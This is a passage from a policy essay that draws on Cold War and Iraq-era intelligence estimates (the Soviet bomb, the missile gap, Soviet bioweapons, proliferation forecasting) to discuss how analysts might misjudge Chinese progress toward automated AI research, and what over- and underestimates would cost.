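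Some American scientists and diplomats predicted in 1945 that the Soviets could test an atomic bomb by 1949. Nancy Gallagher, another contributor to the roundtable, argues that officials who wanted to keep the US monopoly pushed these scientists and diplomats out for favouring international control of atomic energy.

After the test, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told Congress that the estimate had been off by only "a few months", measuring from the earliest date it gave. The committee's chairman then read out the most probable date, which was off by almost four years. An estimate with two dates is easy to defend afterwards, so it helps to decide in advance which date it will be judged by.

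**The missile gap.** Until 1957, US agencies predicted fairly accurately when the first Soviet intercontinental missiles would be ready. Then the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the estimates jumped. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, blames a lack of information and the belief that it was more prudent to assume the worst. When the Soviets stopped testing these missiles for a long period in 1958–59, the agencies disagreed about why. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the Soviets had technical problems, while the Air Force thought they had finished testing and were deploying the missiles. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Air Force was wrong.

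The Air Force made the highest estimates and would have received much of the money for an American response. That gives some reason to suspect bias but doesn't prove it.

The agencies overestimated the Soviets' long-range missiles but greatly underestimated their shorter-range ones. In 1960 they thought the Soviets needed about 250 launchers for the shorter-range missiles, but the Soviets eventually had 709. Americans worried mostly about attacks across oceans, whereas Soviet leaders had enemy bases on their borders. Analysts who assume a rival shares their own country's concerns can therefore overestimate some of its weapons and underestimate others.

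**Soviet biological weapons.** The Soviet Union joined a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on these weapons under cover of the Academy of Sciences, civilian ministries and Biopreparat, which was presented as an ordinary drug organisation. In *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency publicly accused the Soviets of breaking the treaty, but outsiders learned how big the programme was only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Even Biopreparat's managers did not know about decisions at the highest level, so each defector could describe only part of the programme.

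The United States and Britain protested jointly in March 1990, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders debated how to cover up the biological weapons programme.

In their 2002 estimate, US agencies stated as fact that Iraq "has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, note that analysts relied on Saddam Hussein's past use of such weapons, his earlier deceptions and his obstruction of UN inspectors. But the obstruction had another explanation. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a comparison of several countries' nuclear intelligence, describes Iraq's deliberate ambiguity as a way to deter Iran. If a government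 would obstruct inspectors whether it had weapons or was bluffing, obstruction barely changes the odds that it has weapons.

The role of political pressure is disputed. The presidential commission that investigated the failure reported in 2005 that analysts denied changing any judgement because of such pressure, but it also found that they had worked in a climate that discouraged doubt.

### How often estimates are wrong

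Famous failures are poor evidence of how often analysts are right. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount tried to examine the record more systematically in a 2014 study of US estimates of foreign nuclear programmes. Koch's *Weapons grade* describes Montgomery's results as of 2010, when he had examined 16 countries suspected of seeking a bomb, with cases ranging from wartime Germany to Iraq half a century later. US agencies had overestimated nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery thought existing policy had often distorted the analysis. For example, warnings about North Korea became more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened.

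The other seven were not all successes. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an earlier paper from the same research, found that the agencies had overestimated some countries and underestimated others. In the North Korean example, Montgomery doubted that the country had a developed programme to enrich uranium, but in November 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a modern plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. Classifying past errors can therefore require information that arrives years later.

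A later study, Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), reached a more favourable result. It examined nearly 200 US assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of those that could be tested were correct, and accuracy improved greatly over the period because the agencies learned from their early failures.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Montgomery chose countries suspected of wanting a bomb, which are the hard cases. Most countries never try to build one, so an analyst who always answered "no" would usually be right but would miss every bomb. Similarly, an analyst who predicted every month that no Chinese developer had automated its AI research could have an excellent record and still miss the first developer to do so.

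*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compares American, British and West German intelligence assessments of the Indian and Argentine nuclear programs. It finds that the agencies tended to exaggerate only when they expected an arms race, and that more information about a country's intentions did not by itself make their assessments more accurate. In 1969 British intelligence promised six months' warning of an Indian nuclear test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground test, but added that India could probably hide preparations for a simple demonstration. India exploded a device in May 1974, and the British gave no such warning.

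### Which causes apply to AI

The greatest risk is probably that analysts will assume China works the way the United States does, because nearly all the public evidence about automated research comes from American companies. Analysts in the 1940s thought the Soviets would need about as long as the Americans had to build an atomic bomb, but spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Chinese developers can also save time by copying US models' outputs and adopting published methods. Soviet engineers overcame the handicap of poor uranium ore, and the DeepSeek surprise suggests that a shortage of chips may be less of an obstacle than outsiders assume. Analysts could also overestimate China's progress by assuming that Chinese managers want to automate research just because American ones do.

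Lack of access is hardly a problem for open-weight models. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release, whereas the Allies could not inspect Germany's reactor until they had invaded. An error about open-weight models as large as the missile gap could not last for years, because anyone can download and test them. But for unreleased models and automated research, access may be even worse than it was in the Soviet Union. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust five days after the Soviet Union's 1949 nuclear test, but a laboratory that automates its research emits nothing comparable that an aircraft could collect.

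Some capabilities are also easier to misrepresent than others. Private tests make it hard for a developer to exaggerate what a released model can do, but hiding ability is easier. Claims about automated research can mislead in either direction. A company might exaggerate its progress to attract investors, as Iraq bluffed about its weapons to deter Iran. A state might hide a project inside a company with real customers, as the Soviets hid their biological weapons programme inside a pharmaceutical organisation.

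Political pressure fully applies to estimates of China's AI. American officials describe AI as a race with China, and in the nuclear cases agencies exaggerated because they expected an arms race. Companies that want to sell chips to China add pressure in the other direction, since they benefit if Chinese AI developers look harmless.

The biggest difference from the Cold War is that even sound evidence about AI soon goes out of date. The CIA could repeat its forecast of the Soviet bomb for years without it becoming obviously outdated. Suppose a search finds nothing, which lowers the chance that a developer has automated its research to 7%. If a developer that has not automated has a 2% chance of doing so each month, then after six months without new evidence the chance is back up to 18%, the same as if the analyst had seen a positive sign at the start.

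Fast change also helps analysts learn, because they quickly find out whether a forecast about released models was right. The agencies in Miller's study took about a decade to learn from their failures, but forecasters of Chinese models could do so in a year or two if they wrote down forecasts with dates and numbers. Learning from forecasts about automated research will be much harder, because analysts may never find out whether they were right.

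### What each error costs

Overestimates can contribute to wars. The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs helped justify the invasion, and a mistaken report that a Chinese lab was about to automate its research could strengthen the case for attacking the lab.

Overestimates can also feed a race, and a programme can continue after the fear that justified it has faded. The United States started its atomic bomb project mainly because it feared a German one. By June 1944, Wellerstein notes, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was telling members of Congress about the race with Germany in the past tense, but the project went on. A year later the United States used the bomb on Japan, which was nowhere near having one.

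The Soviet biological programme may be another example. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that US intelligence may have inadvertently encouraged it by spreading false stories that led Soviet leaders to believe the Americans had a secret programme too. China also has to estimate what American laboratories are doing and could make the same mistake.

Underestimating a rival leaves defences unready, as happened to anyone who expected Chinese models to take eight months to match Mythos Preview's hacking skills. The surprise can also provoke a rushed and expensive response. For example, the Soviet atomic test was one of the reasons for NSC 68, the April 1950 policy paper that called for massive US military spending.

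Underestimating a rival can also make an agreement seem unnecessary. In 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch offered the Soviets terms for international control of atomic energy that they were certain to reject. Gallagher argues that Baruch saw no reason to compromise because he expected the US atomic monopoly to last. Stalin might have refused better terms too. But an American president who thought China was years from automating AI research might see no urgency in negotiating limits on it.

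Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a rival's capabilities depends on the situation. Rovner points out that overestimating Germany's bomb project did little harm, because the Allies were already fighting to destroy the Nazi government, while missing a real bomb could have been catastrophic. In 2003 the United States could choose whether to go to war with Iraq, so a false alarm did far more harm.

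### Planning on the worst assumption

One reason to assume the worst is that there may be little warning. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that nobody can know how AI will develop, so leaders should prepare for crises that might arrive this decade, even if some of the preparations seem unnecessary now. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that AI capabilities may improve in sudden jumps, and recommends that a government project have detailed plans ready in case an adversary develops AGI. Even a roughly correct forecast may not be enough. US agencies predicted the general course of North Korea's weapons programme for decades but did not foresee its rapid progress in 2017, according to WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*.

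Cold War analysts similarly thought that underestimating the Soviets could bring defeat, while overestimating them would only mean spending more on defense than necessary. Garthoff objects that they treated Soviet plans as fixed, when those plans depended partly on what the United States did. American preparations increase the danger if a rival responds by speeding up.

Assuming the worst about several things at once also produces very unlikely scenarios. Suppose three things each have a 20% chance of being true: a Chinese developer has a much better secret model, it has enough spare chips, and it has automated its research. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8%. They are probably linked, which would make the true figure higher, but a planner who assumes all three won't notice how unlikely the combination is.

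Planners may also imagine the wrong worst case. Intelligence agencies prepared for hundreds of Soviet missiles aimed at America but missed the hundreds that the Soviets were building to hit Europe and Asia.

The objections are strongest when a worst-case assumption gets into the estimate itself. If analysts quietly raise a 10% chance to 50% to be safe, officials can no longer judge for themselves how much risk to accept. Garthoff thinks policymakers, not intelligence officers, should make that choice. Analysts should report the probability they actually believe, and officials should decide separately which precautions it justifies.

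Some precautions are worth taking at almost any probability. Fixing software flaws faster and protecting model weights from theft would be useful even if no Chinese developer ever automated its research, and neither threatens China. If they cost a fiftieth of the loss they would prevent, they are worth taking at any probability above 2%, which is well below even the 7% that remained after the search found nothing. Dropping safety tests to move faster, however, adds a danger of its own and gives China a reason to do the same. An attack on a data centre could do as much harm as the disaster it was meant to prevent, so a probability near 18% could not justify it.
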